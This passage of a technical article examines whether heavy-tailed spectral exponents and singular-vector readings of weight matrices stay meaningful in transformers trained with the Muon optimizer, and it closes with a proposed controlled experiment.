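The baseline is also unusual because Pang and colleagues applied Muon to the embedding and output layers, which most developers leave to AdamW. HTMuon's 135-million-parameter run took 6.57 hours with exact SVDs, compared with 1.40 hours for Muon. A faster approximation took 2.17 hours and kept most of the improvement.

Pang and colleagues also tried replacing the momentum's singular values with the fixed sequence $i^{-0.25}$. This lowered α too, and it reduced perplexity by 0.28 and 0.58 in the two small models. Slightly steeper updates seem to have helped in these experiments. But each of these optimizers changed the weights by changing the updates, so the lower α could be a side effect of whatever reduced the loss. SAMuon suggests the opposite, because it reached Muon's loss with fewer tokens although its weight spectra should be at least as flat as Muon's.

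### Comparing Muon with AdamW

Muon had lower perplexity than AdamW at all four model sizes in the table, by 3.05 points in the smallest and 0.78 in the largest. Since Muon usually gives flatter spectra, α might well rank the two optimizers in the wrong order. Pang and colleagues don't report α for Adam or AdamW, so their results don't show whether it does. Chen and colleagues plotted the singular values of the query, key and value matrices of a 0.5-billion-parameter Llama model under Muon and AdamW. They found signs of regularization only under Muon, but didn't give exponents.

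Martin made a direct comparison by training a three-layer network on MNIST with each optimizer. Muon reached high accuracy sooner, and after 20 epochs (passes through the data) the two were about equally accurate. Their exponents were very different:

| Layer | AdamW, first 20 epochs | Muon, first 20 epochs | Muon, by 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Quickly fell below 2 and stayed there | Fluctuated, then stayed near 4 | Approached 2 |
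| Second | Approached 2 | Fluctuated, then stayed near 4 | Approached 2 |
| Third | Approached 2 | Approached 2 | Approached 2 |

The clearest case is the second layer, whose α was nearly ideal under AdamW and about 4 under Muon, although the Muon-trained network was no less accurate. Over the long run, Muon's α moved toward 2 while its accuracy rose slowly, so α may still indicate progress within a single Muon run.

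Martin interprets the result differently, as AdamW overfitting the first layer while Muon approaches the ideal α of 2 slowly from above, without overfitting. This would make Muon's higher α an advantage, whereas Pang and colleagues treat it as a disadvantage. Both views are consistent with an optimum at 2, because a higher α can be an improvement if AdamW's layers are below 2 but is worse if they are above it. But this flexibility makes the theory hard to test on optimizers unless someone predicts in advance which model will be better.

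The experiment is small, and Martin didn't tune the learning rates. Martin also fitted the first layer with different WeightWatcher settings for the two optimizers, using an option for Muon that excludes the largest outliers. Since outliers lower the estimate, excluding them could exaggerate the difference between the optimizers in that layer, but it wouldn't explain the difference in the second layer.

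In another experiment, Martin changed α more directly with WW-PGD, an add-on to AdamW that adjusts the singular values after every epoch to move the tail toward α = 2. Over five runs on MNIST, it brought α closer to 2 in all three layers, but test accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. In a preliminary test on a badly overfitted network, however, continuing training with WW-PGD restored the lost test accuracy. Correcting α may therefore help mainly when a network has overfitted.

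Architecture, like the optimizer, can make α a misleading measure of model quality. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* compares ordinary transformers with ones in which a function that limits the size of activations replaces layer normalization. In the largest models, trained on 118 million tokens, 92.2% of the modified model's layers had an α below 6, compared with 63.6% for the ordinary model, but the modified model's validation loss was 27.9% higher.

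### Where heavy tails come from

If heavy tails came only from the data, α could have the same meaning under every optimizer. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, argue against this explanation because networks with different architectures have different exponents even when they learn from the same data. In their model, three things make tails heavier:

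- complex correlations in the data;
- a lower training "temperature", meaning that training concentrates more on low-loss solutions and stays less close to the random starting point;
- less freedom in the directions of the eigenvectors, which weakens the repulsion between eigenvalues.

The second and third could plausibly depend on the optimizer. But the model describes a generic random optimizer, so it doesn't predict how much Muon and AdamW should differ. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, had already shown that spectra are sensitive to training settings. They produced every stage of their theory in one small network, from random to heavy-tailed and beyond, by changing only the batch size.

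Hodgkinson and colleagues also predict that the tail of a weight matrix's spectrum follows a power law multiplied by an exponential cutoff, $\lambda^{-\alpha}e^{-\beta\lambda}$, and they cite evidence that this form can fit real weights better than a plain power law. The exponential factor removes some of the largest values, which makes a plain power-law fit overestimate α. If Muon mainly limits the largest values, its fitted α could be higher than AdamW's even if the rest of the tail has the same exponent.

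### What a calibrated use of α would require

The first requirement is a separate reference scale for α in models trained with Muon. Researchers would need to train many such models, varying their size, data and training length, and check which values of α go with low loss on held-out text. The best value might not be 2. They would also need to show that α predicts something that model size and training length don't already predict.

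Pairs of equally good models would show how much of the difference in α comes from the optimizer. The two NanoChat models that Qu and colleagues tuned to similar benchmark scores are a good first pair. If α is 1 higher under Muon in the same type of matrix, for example, a Muon-trained layer with an α of 3 shouldn't count as worse than an AdamW-trained layer with an α of 2. One pair wouldn't be enough, because the difference may vary with learning rate, weight decay and training length.

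The fits also have to be comparable, which means using the same software settings for both optimizers, reporting the cutoff and the number of values above it, and testing whether a truncated power law fits better. Martin also recommends shuffling the entries of each matrix and recomputing its spectrum. Shuffling destroys the learned arrangement of the weights, so any outliers that remain come from a few unusually large entries and could distort the fit.

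An average over a whole model can mix matrices from different optimizers, so the AdamW-trained embedding and output head belong in a separate group. Models with per-head Muon updates, such as GLM-5, also need a separate fit for each attention head, but a head with 128 singular values has few in the tail. If 30 of them are above the cutoff and the fitted α is 3, the standard error of α is about 0.37.

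## Reading singular vectors, and why it needs gaps between singular values

The exponent α depends only on a matrix's singular values. Interpretability researchers also read the singular vectors, which can indicate what a matrix responds to and what it adds to the network's computation. These readings depend on gaps between the singular values, because when two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can turn their singular vectors into mixtures of each other.

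### From a singular vector to a list of tokens

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every attention head and feed-forward layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. In an attention head, the value and output matrices act one after the other, so researchers usually multiply them into a single output-value matrix, $W_{OV} = W_OW_V$. For each pair of singular vectors, the head reads along $v_i$ and adds its output along $u_i$ to the attending token's stream.

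Multiplying $u_i$ by the output head's matrix $W_U$ gives a vector, $W_Uu_i$, with a score for every token in the vocabulary. The direction promotes the highest-scoring tokens. This also works for a feed-forward layer's output matrix. For the layer's input matrix, the vectors in the residual stream are the $v_i$, so researchers read those instead. Flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so the lowest-scoring tokens can be just as informative as the highest-scoring ones.

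The method goes back to Millidge and Black (2022). Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, credit them with showing that the lists often form recognizable clusters and that singular vectors can be used to edit a model. In one late attention head of GPT-2 Medium, for example, different directions gave lists related to recordings, newspapers and social media. The strongest direction often gave a list of common words. Random matrices gave no recognizable clusters.

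*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) applies a similar idea to the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 models. It treats each direction as a detector for an input pattern, paired with an "effector" that determines the output, and measures how much each pair contributes directly to a prediction. The method is orders of magnitude faster than training a separate model to explain the network.

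A token list ignores all the layers between the direction and the output. Manvi and Tajreen tested how much this matters in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B by adding singular directions to the residual stream and comparing the resulting changes in token scores with the predicted ones. For feed-forward output matrices, the rank correlation was close to zero in the first six layers and 0.91 in the last. A token list can therefore describe a late direction well but be almost meaningless for an early one.

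### Tests in GPT-2, CLIP and Gemma

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, asked how many singular directions GPT-2 Small needs for a given task. They gave each direction of every attention and feed-forward matrix a mask $m_i$ between 0 and 1, froze the weights, and trained the masks to minimize

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p \,\|\, p_m\big] + \lambda\sum_i m_i.$$

The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_m$ are from the original predictions $p$, and the second pushes masks toward zero. In most matrices, a masked direction received its input from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer, rather than being deleted.

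| Task | Directions masked | Accuracy, masked and full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient in a sentence about two people | 91.3% | 70%, 79% | 77% |
| Continuing with a larger number | 95.2% | – | 33% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 75%, 77% | 86% |

A few percent of the directions were nearly enough for the pronoun task, but not for the number task, where the exact-match score was only 33%.

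Ahmad and colleagues also examined one attention head that earlier work had identified as important for naming the recipient. Its strongest singular direction responded to the first token of the text, the 7th separated names from actions, and the 28th responded to people's names. This suggests that one head performs several functions along different directions. But their method can only choose among singular directions, so it would miss a function whose direction combines several of them.

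*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) tested whether other perpendicular directions would work as well as the singular vectors. It used the query-key matrices of Pythia-160M, which determine where a head attends. On a prompt that required naming a recipient, one to four singular vectors typically accounted for a head's attention to the relevant token. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the contributions spread over many directions. Random perpendicular directions therefore did not work as well, at least for the heads and prompt tested.

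Researchers can also compare singular vectors from CLIP with written concepts, because CLIP places images and text in a shared space. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) describes each singular vector of the output-value matrices in the last four layers of a CLIP vision transformer as a combination of a few related concepts, such as "pink red" and "red telephone".

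They then edited the model on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. A language model picked out the singular vectors whose concepts were about backgrounds, and the researchers set their singular values to zero. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7% overall and from 47.9% to 70.6% for the worst group of images, while removing the same number of random directions slightly lowered both. Removing whole attention heads gave 81.8% and 68.0%, so most of the gain didn't require singular vectors. Other edits raised accuracy on three classification datasets by at most one point, and suppressing unsafe concepts barely changed retrieval for unsafe queries.

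Manvi and Tajreen question whether one SVD of the whole matrix is the right decomposition. They cut Gemma's matrices into blocks of columns, took the SVD of each block, and measured what share of the layer's output lay along each direction. In the feed-forward output matrix of layer 12, directions from the blocks captured 12.2% of the output on average, while the same number of whole-matrix directions captured 1.5%.

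But this comparison favors the blocks by construction. At the default block size, it involves 36 directions. Whole-matrix singular vectors are perpendicular, so their shares of the output can't add up to more than 100%, which is an average of at most 2.8% each. Directions from different blocks can overlap, so their shares can include the same output many times. The 36 whole-matrix directions together captured more than half of the output, so the result is not strong evidence against ordinary SVD.

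GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma 2 and this version of CLIP are all older than Muon, so none of these successes shows that the method works on Muon-trained weights.

### Small singular values also carry information

The directions that matter for a task often aren't the ones with the largest singular values. Ahmad and colleagues selected directions that preserved GPT-2's predictions much better than those with the largest singular values. In Pythia, Franco and colleagues found that the largest contributions to attention often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. A direction's contribution depends on the activations as well as on $\sigma_i$, so a direction with a small $\sigma_i$ can contribute the most if the activations are large along it.

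Staats and colleagues tested this by deleting a tenth of the singular values at a time from all matrices of one type in Pythia. Deleting the largest tenth always increased perplexity a lot. In the feed-forward matrices, however, deleting the smallest tenth increased it more than deleting a tenth from the middle. Their explanation is that the singular values of a rectangular matrix all start well above zero, so training can store information by lowering them as well as by raising them.

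Deleting BERT's smallest singular values hurt the model only when they were deleted after fine-tuning. Deleting them before fine-tuning the model to answer yes-or-no questions hardly changed its final accuracy. Reading only the top few directions could therefore miss much of what fine-tuning added.

Weak directions are often harder to read because their singular values are closer together. If the 64 singular values of an attention head fall exponentially from 10 to 1, the two largest differ by 0.36 and the two smallest by 0.04.

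### How far a small disturbance turns a singular vector

Suppose a disturbance $E$ changes the weights from $W$ to $W + E$. It could come from another batch of training data, a different random seed or rounding. Wedin's theorem, which Franco and colleagues use in their proofs, limits the angle $\theta$ by which a singular vector can turn:

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|E\|_2}{\delta}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance from the vector's original singular value to the nearest of the disturbed matrix's other singular values. In a rectangular matrix, zero counts as one of these other values. The Davis-Kahan theorem gives the same kind of bound for the eigenvectors of symmetric matrices. When the singular gap is much larger than the disturbance, a singular vector turns by at most roughly the size of the disturbance divided by the gap, in radians.

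For a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with positive singular values, one can calculate the angle exactly. A disturbance of 0.1 in both off-diagonal entries gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & b \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tan 2\theta = \frac{0.2}{a-b}.$$

| Singular values before | Singular values after | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 10.002 and 4.998 | 1.1° |
| 5.05 and 5 | 5.128 and 4.922 | 38° |
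| 5 and 5 | 5.1 and 4.9 | 45° from the axes |

The disturbance is the same in every row and hardly changes the singular values. In the last row, the singular vectors would end up at 45 degrees even if the disturbance were 0.0001, because any pair of perpendicular directions works equally well as singular vectors of the original matrix.

The subspace that the two vectors span is much more stable. If we add a third direction with singular value 1 to the 5.05 and 5, and put 0.1 in every off-diagonal entry, the first two singular vectors still turn by about 38 degrees within their plane, but the plane tilts by only about 2 degrees. The tilt is small because the gap between the first two singular values and the third is about 4. A group of similar singular values can therefore have a well-defined subspace even if its individual vectors are arbitrary.

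In large matrices, a very small disturbance can be enough to mix singular vectors. A 4,096 × 4,096 random Gaussian matrix, scaled so that its singular values lie between 0 and 2, has neighboring singular values about 0.0005 apart on average. If noise changes the weights by 3% of their Frobenius norm, the part of the noise that connects any two singular directions is also about 0.0005, so neighbors mix heavily. The singular vectors of an outlier with a singular value of 3 would turn by less than one degree. Outliers are therefore much safer to read than directions inside the random band.

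Real weights provide some suggestive evidence. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) read the singular vectors of three models' output heads. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest singular value is 135, and the next 19 fall slowly from 23 to 14. Many of these directions promote tokens from unrelated languages and subjects. In GPT-OSS-120B, whose singular values fall more steeply, Miyashita found more distinct groups, such as software terms and category nouns.

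We would expect this if small gaps cause mixing, but the evidence is weak. The average drop from one singular value to the next is 2.6% in Qwen's plateau and 4.4% over the same range in GPT-OSS, which isn't a large difference. Miyashita's own coherence score is higher for Qwen (0.25) than for GPT-OSS (0.14), and the models also differ in training data.

### Facts stored with equal strength

The associative memory that Wang and colleagues used to model rare facts shows what a missing gap does to interpretation. The following argument is a deduction from the algebra, not an experimental result. Suppose the keys $k_i$ are again perpendicular unit vectors, as are the values $z_i$, and fact $i$ has strength $s_i$:

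$$W = \sum_i s_i\, z_i k_i^\top.$$

If the strengths are all different, this SVD is unique apart from signs, so anyone who computes it recovers every fact separately.

Now let two facts have a strength of 1. The first links France to Paris and the second links Japan to Tokyo. Define

$$k_\pm = \frac{k_1 \pm k_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_\pm = \frac{z_1 \pm z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Multiplying out the products shows that

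$$z_1k_1^\top + z_2k_2^\top = z_+k_+^\top + z_-k_-^\top.$$

Both sides are valid SVDs of the same matrix. The left side lists the two facts, while the right side has one direction that links "France plus Japan" to "Paris plus Tokyo" and another that links their differences. If the columns of $K$ and $Z$ are the keys and values of any number of equally strong facts, then $ZK^\top = (ZR)(KR)^\top$ for every orthogonal matrix $R$. So any rotation of the facts gives an equally valid SVD, and which one the software returns is arbitrary.

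$Wk_1$ is still exactly $z_1$, so the network hasn't lost anything. But someone who has the weights and not the keys can't tell which rotation corresponds to the facts. If "Paris" and "Tokyo" were at the top of one list, they would suggest a general feature for capital cities, although the matrix stores two separate facts. With 1,000 equally strong facts, a typical singular vector would be a mixture of all of them.

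In the idealized version of this memory, exact orthogonalization stores all facts with nearly equal strength, which is best for recalling rare facts but worst for reading them with SVD.

Real keys and values also overlap slightly. If two equally strong facts have keys with overlap $c$ and values with the same overlap, the SVD is unique again, with singular values $1+c$ and $1-c$. But its singular vectors point exactly along the sums and differences of the two keys and of the two values, rather than along the individual facts. A gap therefore makes a singular vector well defined, but doesn't ensure that it means anything on its own. The singular vectors separate the facts only if the facts' strengths differ by a larger percentage than the overlap, which is typically about 3% for random vectors in 1,000 dimensions.

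Franco and colleagues trained a small model in which an attention head had to match 20 pairs of features. They gave the pairs different target strengths, from 26 down to 7, which is the favorable case for reading singular vectors. After training, each feature lined up with its own singular vector, in order of strength. Their proof that a head's top singular vectors align with its features covers only a single pair, so it doesn't address pairs of equal strength.

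### Alternatives to reading individual singular vectors

Comparing subspaces avoids the problem, provided that a gap separates each subspace's singular values from the rest. Gentile and colleagues found that the singular-vector subspaces of CLIP's attention heads changed very little during fine-tuning on flowers, pets or birds. Such a comparison can show whether two models use the same directions overall, but not which fact lies along which direction.

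Activation-weighted SVD uses the data to break ties. Instead of $W$, it decomposes $WC^{1/2}$, where $C$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the layer's inputs. If fact $i$ makes up a fraction $p_i$ of the inputs to the memory, then

$$WC^{1/2} = \sum_i s_i\sqrt{p_i}\; z_ik_i^\top,$$

so facts of equal strength get different singular values if they occur at different rates. This helps mostly with common facts. If frequencies are proportional to $1/i$, the 10th and 11th singular values differ by about 5%, but the 1,000th and 1,001st by only 0.05%. Tail associations would still be mixed together.

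Other methods also combine weights with activations before taking an SVD. Manvi and Tajreen found that Gemma's raw value matrices and one of its feed-forward input matrices failed their tests, so they used versions that account for how the network typically uses those matrices. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* computes a linear map that reproduces the model's behavior on one input, then decodes the map's singular vectors into tokens. The gaps between the singular values of these new matrices can also be small.

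Sparse dictionaries, such as those that sparse autoencoders learn, don't need gaps. A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions, chosen so that each activation is a combination of only a few. In the simple memory, each input is a single key, so a sparse dictionary would ideally recover the keys however strong the facts are. It can also contain more directions than the space has dimensions, which an SVD can't. But it describes the activations rather than the weights, and Gentile and colleagues note that training on similar data can produce entirely different dictionaries.

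Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use ablation-based parameter decomposition to write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, which don't have to be perpendicular and can outnumber the matrix's rows and columns. They train these parts so that each input needs as few of them as possible, and so that removing any combination of the others hardly changes the output. To make this test strict, they search during training for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

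In the example with two facts, this would favor the original facts over their mixtures. The input "France" needs only one of the original parts but both of the mixed ones. Without the "difference" part, "France" would retrieve Paris and Tokyo equally. This argument doesn't depend on the strengths of the facts.

Braun and colleagues found readable parts in a four-layer language model and used them to manually edit its emoticon predictions. Unlike an SVD of the weights, their method requires data and a long optimization. Their model has 67 million parameters, and Kimi K2 has about 15,000 times as many.

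## Whether spectral signals survive in Muon-trained transformers

No published study appears to have interpreted the singular vectors of a Muon-trained language model or compared them with those of a matching model trained with Adam. Researchers have measured the singular values of Muon-trained models, including Moonlight and Kimi K2, but singular values don't show whether the top singular vectors are still interpretable. Any claim about how Muon affects interpretability is therefore an inference.

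The nearest comparisons use toy models or tools other than singular-value analysis. Dragutinović and colleagues plotted the singular values, value matrix and key vectors of a three-head linear attention model trained with gradient descent and with spectral descent. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) uses Fourier analysis and fitted decoders to study transformers that generalize long after fitting their training data.

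### Which optimizers trained the models in SVD studies

The most recent models in these studies are the three whose output heads Miyashita read, and their developers don't name the optimizer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the hardware, software and 2.1 million GPU-hours used to train GPT-OSS-120B. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the team chose learning rates and batch sizes, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes how the optimizer's state was split across chips.

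| Study | Model | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Miyashita | GPT-OSS-120B | Undisclosed, could be Muon |
| Miyashita | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Undisclosed, but older than the first large Muon runs |
| Miyashita; Manvi and Tajreen | Gemma-2-2B | Undisclosed, but older than Muon |
| Ahmad and colleagues; *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* | GPT-2 | Older than Muon |
| Franco and colleagues | Pythia | Older than Muon |
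| Staats and colleagues | BERT, Pythia, Llama-8B | Older than Muon |
| Gentile and colleagues | CLIP | Older than Muon |

Even if OpenAI used Muon for GPT-OSS-120B, we could learn little about Muon from Miyashita's output-head results. The standard recipe, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also describes, still trains the output head with AdamW. The three heads also aren't fully comparable. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B each use one matrix as both embedding and output head, so its spectrum reflects both functions, while GPT-OSS-120B uses separate matrices.

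For the same reason, the check Miyashita proposes should mostly carry over to Muon-trained models. Developers would inspect the output head for problematic vocabulary before releasing a model. In both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, this check revealed directions whose tokens Miyashita considered too offensive to print.

### Energy in the top directions

The best-established change is that the top singular directions hold a smaller share of the squared Frobenius norm under Muon, as Wang and colleagues measured. A moderate change in how steeply the singular values fall can change this share a lot. For example, if a matrix has 1,000 singular values that fall as $k^{-0.5}$, the top ten directions hold 39% of the squared Frobenius norm. If the singular values fall as $k^{-0.25}$, the top ten hold only 8%.

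The top ten directions of a matrix therefore hold much less of its energy when its singular values are flatter. But a direction's energy is not a good guide to its importance, so this lower coverage matters less than it seems to. In GPT-2 and Pythia, many of the directions that mattered for a task had small singular values.

### Outliers above the random band

Outlier singular values are more likely to survive. A random square matrix has a stable rank of about a quarter of its width. If a trained matrix has a lower stable rank, its largest singular value must lie above the random band for a matrix with the same Frobenius norm. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that stable ranks in Moonlight and Kimi K2 were a small fraction of the maximum, so many of these matrices probably have at least one outlier.

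Muon could also create outliers that Adam wouldn't. Take the earlier illustration, in which random orthogonal updates have a small average alignment $a$ with one fixed pair of directions. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the recurring part levels off at $a/\lambda$. It stands out if it exceeds half of the random part's largest singular value, which is $\sqrt{\eta/(2\lambda)}$. The condition is therefore

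$$a > \sqrt{\frac{\eta\lambda}{2}}.$$

For $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, an average alignment of 0.007 is enough. This is well below the chance alignment of a single update to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, so a feature that is undetectable in any one update could still become visible in the trained weights. Learning-rate decay lowers the threshold further if training continues long enough for the weights to adjust.

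This is the best argument that Muon could help interpretability, since rare features might become distinguishable from noise. But Xie's result implies that when noise dominates the gradient, rare features again have much lower alignment than common ones.

In the Mamba models of Battalov and colleagues, however, Muon left the input projections close to random. If transformers behaved the same way, few directions would stand out.

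The band of singular values calculated from the initialization may be too narrow to serve as a random baseline, because Muon's updates add their own random part to the weights. Shuffling the entries of the trained matrix gives a baseline with the same Frobenius norm as the trained weights.

### Readability and stability of singular vectors

Flatter spectra have smaller gaps between singular values, which makes individual singular vectors less reliable. The 10th and 11th singular values differ by 4.7% in the steeper example spectrum and 2.4% in the flatter one. A disturbance that couples these two directions with a strength of 1% of the 10th singular value rotates them by about 12 degrees in the first spectrum and 20 degrees in the second. Storing weights at low precision adds another disturbance. For example, OpenAI stores the expert weights of GPT-OSS at 4.25 bits per parameter.

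No one has measured how stable singular vectors are between Muon runs with different random seeds. Wang and colleagues found that Muon's spectra hardly varied over ten seeds, but two matrices can have the same singular values and completely different singular vectors. Comparing the vectors entry by entry wouldn't work, because independently trained networks don't share a coordinate system. The token scores $W_Uu_i$ are easier to compare, since both models have the same vocabulary.

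On the other hand, each singular vector might describe its feature more accurately under Muon than under Adam. Qu and colleagues studied a linear layer that has to map one input $x$ to one target $y$. Starting from zero with suitably shrinking steps, simplified Muon and sign descent (a stand-in for Adam) converge to

$$W_{\text{Muon}} = \frac{y\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}, \qquad W_{\text{sign}} = \frac{y\,\operatorname{sign}(x)^\top}{\sum_i |x_i|}.$$

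Both matrices have rank one and map $x$ to $y$ exactly. But the input singular vector points along $x$ under Muon and along $\operatorname{sign}(x)$ under sign descent, so an interpreter would recover the true input direction only from the Muon solution. For a random Gaussian input with many entries, the direction recovered from the sign descent solution would be off by about 37 degrees.

This example has only one feature, so it has no other features to mix with, and real Adam is less extreme than sign descent. Still, the example shows that a smaller gap and a less accurate direction are different problems. Probably the first few directions of a Muon-trained matrix, where gaps are largest, remain about as readable as those of an Adam-trained matrix, while directions further down become less readable.

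### Low-rank truncation and fine-tuning changes

Researchers have tested Muon-trained language models for low-rank structure only by truncation. These models tolerate only moderate truncation, so a researcher who wants to interpret a simplified copy may have to keep many directions. Whether an AdamW-trained model would require fewer depends on the compression method.

One can also take the SVD of the fine-tuning change, $W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$, to look for what the model has just learned. The fine-tuning optimizer should matter most here. Muon spreads even a simple change over many directions, so a high-rank change needn't mean the model learned many different things.

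The pretraining optimizer also affects fine-tuning. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned their two NanoChat models on WikiText-2, updating either all the weights or only a LoRA correction. The table shows perplexity after fine-tuning as a fraction of perplexity before it, averaged over three seeds.

| Fine-tuning method | Muon-pretrained | Adam-pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
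| All weights, Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| LoRA, Adam | 0.733 | 0.721 |

Switching optimizers gave worse results in every case, though LoRA narrowed the gap. Qu and colleagues argue that a mismatched optimizer disrupts knowledge from pretraining. If so, the top directions of the weight change may partly reflect this disruption instead of what the model learned. Nobody seems to have examined the directions to check this.

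### Evidence from activations

Activation outliers are values far larger than the rest, often in the same few coordinates for every input. Kurtosis measures how extreme they are. It is the mean fourth power of the values divided by the square of their mean square. *Advancing Model Refinement* (Sander, Jalaian and Dasari, 2026) originally reported that fine-tuning with Muon made models more robust to 4-bit quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory. The paper's kurtosis comparison used the same models.

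This study is not evidence about Muon because, according to the correction notice, the training software had replaced the optimizers for both the "Muon" and "Adam" models with AdamW. Quantizing the same model repeatedly also changed some benchmark scores by several points.

Other evidence does suggest that Muon produces fewer outliers. In *Beyond Outliers* (2025), Muon had the lowest ratio of largest to median value among the optimizers compared. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, a 2025 recipe by Park and others that combines Muon with two architectural changes. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way on one trillion tokens performed much better when quantized to 4 bits than an Adam-trained one, but the comparison doesn't separate Muon's effect from that of the architectural changes.

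Robustness to quantization is also an unreliable sign of fewer outliers. In *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026), the kurtosis of a model's weights rose from 1.2 to 27.9 during training, then fell in the same phase that the model's 4-bit version collapsed.

Park and others attribute the outliers to Adam's separate rescaling of each weight. This is plausible, because Adam depends on the coordinate axes and Muon doesn't. But kurtosis also depends on the axes, so it gives little information about spectra. An activation vector with 100 entries, only one of them nonzero, has a kurtosis of 100. Rotating the coordinates can spread the vector evenly over all entries and reduce its kurtosis to 1, but doesn't change the singular values of any set of activations.

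The evidence closest to interpretability comes from Ruan and colleagues, who trained probes, linear classifiers that predict information from activations, on each layer of their networks. At nearly every layer, the probes scored the correct label above the alternatives by a larger margin in networks trained with Muon than in those trained with Adam or SGD. The labels were the networks' own training targets, so the result doesn't show that finer concepts are easier to read, but it does show that Muon didn't make the activations unreadable.

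Probes depend less on weight spectra because the labels determine which direction to look for. An SVD of the weights can't separate two facts of equal strength, but a probe can if their activations differ. Sparse autoencoders don't need gaps between singular values either. Both methods still depend partly on the weights. Activations in Muon-trained models are spread over more directions, so a sparse autoencoder might need a larger dictionary, and principal component analysis of the activations has the same problem with small gaps as SVD.

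### An experiment that could settle the question

The NanoChat models of Qu and colleagues are a good starting point, with 561 million parameters and about 11 billion training tokens. An experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Train five models with Muon and five with AdamW on the same data, using a different random seed for each model within a group. AdamW trains the embedding and output head in both groups.
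2. Train five more Muon models on less data, with a complete learning-rate schedule, so that they finish at AdamW's loss. If a difference appears in both comparisons, neither lower loss nor less data can explain it alone.
3. Add invented biographies to the training text, some appearing only a few times and others often, so that the researchers know which facts to look for.
4. Choose singular vectors from the top, middle and bottom of each spectrum. For each one, record its singular value, the gap to its nearest neighbor, its position relative to the random band, and how far it turned between the last two checkpoints.
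5. Have one rater describe each direction from its top tokens and the passages that activate it most. A second rater uses the description to predict which new passages activate the direction. Neither knows the optimizer or whether the direction is a control.
6. Remove each direction from the weights and measure whether the loss rises more on the passages that the description picks out than on other text.

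The readability test should include two sets of controls: random directions, to show how often raters find meaning in noise, and random rotations of neighboring singular vectors. If these rotated mixtures are as readable as the originals, the SVD has found a meaningful subspace but not meaningful individual directions. In the removal test, removing a random control should change the layer's output by the same amount as removing the direction it is compared with. Otherwise, directions with large singular values would seem important only because removing them changes the output more.

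The scores should be continuous, because pass thresholds as low as those Manvi and Tajreen used couldn't distinguish between two optimizers. All 182 of the matrices they tested in Gemma passed. For the effect of adding a direction, a rank correlation of 0.05 with the predicted token scores was enough to pass.

Equal loss doesn't guarantee equivalent models either. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that, beyond a certain amount of pretraining data, AdamW-trained models did better after fine-tuning even though Muon-trained ones reached a lower pretraining loss. The paper attributes this to AdamW's outputs being more robust to small random disturbances. The experiment should therefore be repeated with more data before anyone applies its results to models like Kimi K2.

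Comparing directions with the same gap would help explain any difference in readability. If Muon's directions are less readable overall but equally readable at the same gap, small gaps are probably the cause, and reading subspaces instead of single directions should help. If they are less readable even at the same gap, Muon must affect the features in some other way. The biographies would show whether rare facts produce outliers under Muon and whether one singular vector is enough to identify each fact.

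Directions within one model aren't independent, so each model should count as a single observation. There are 252 ways to divide ten models into two groups of five, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value in a permutation test is 2/252, or 0.8%. With three models per group, it would be 10%, above the usual 5% threshold.

Each full run takes about $3.7\times10^{19}$ operations, based on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly 26 hours on one H100 GPU at 40% utilization. All 15 runs would need at most about 400 GPU-hours, around 1/5,000 of what OpenAI used for GPT-OSS-120B. Rating the directions would probably take more effort than training the models.
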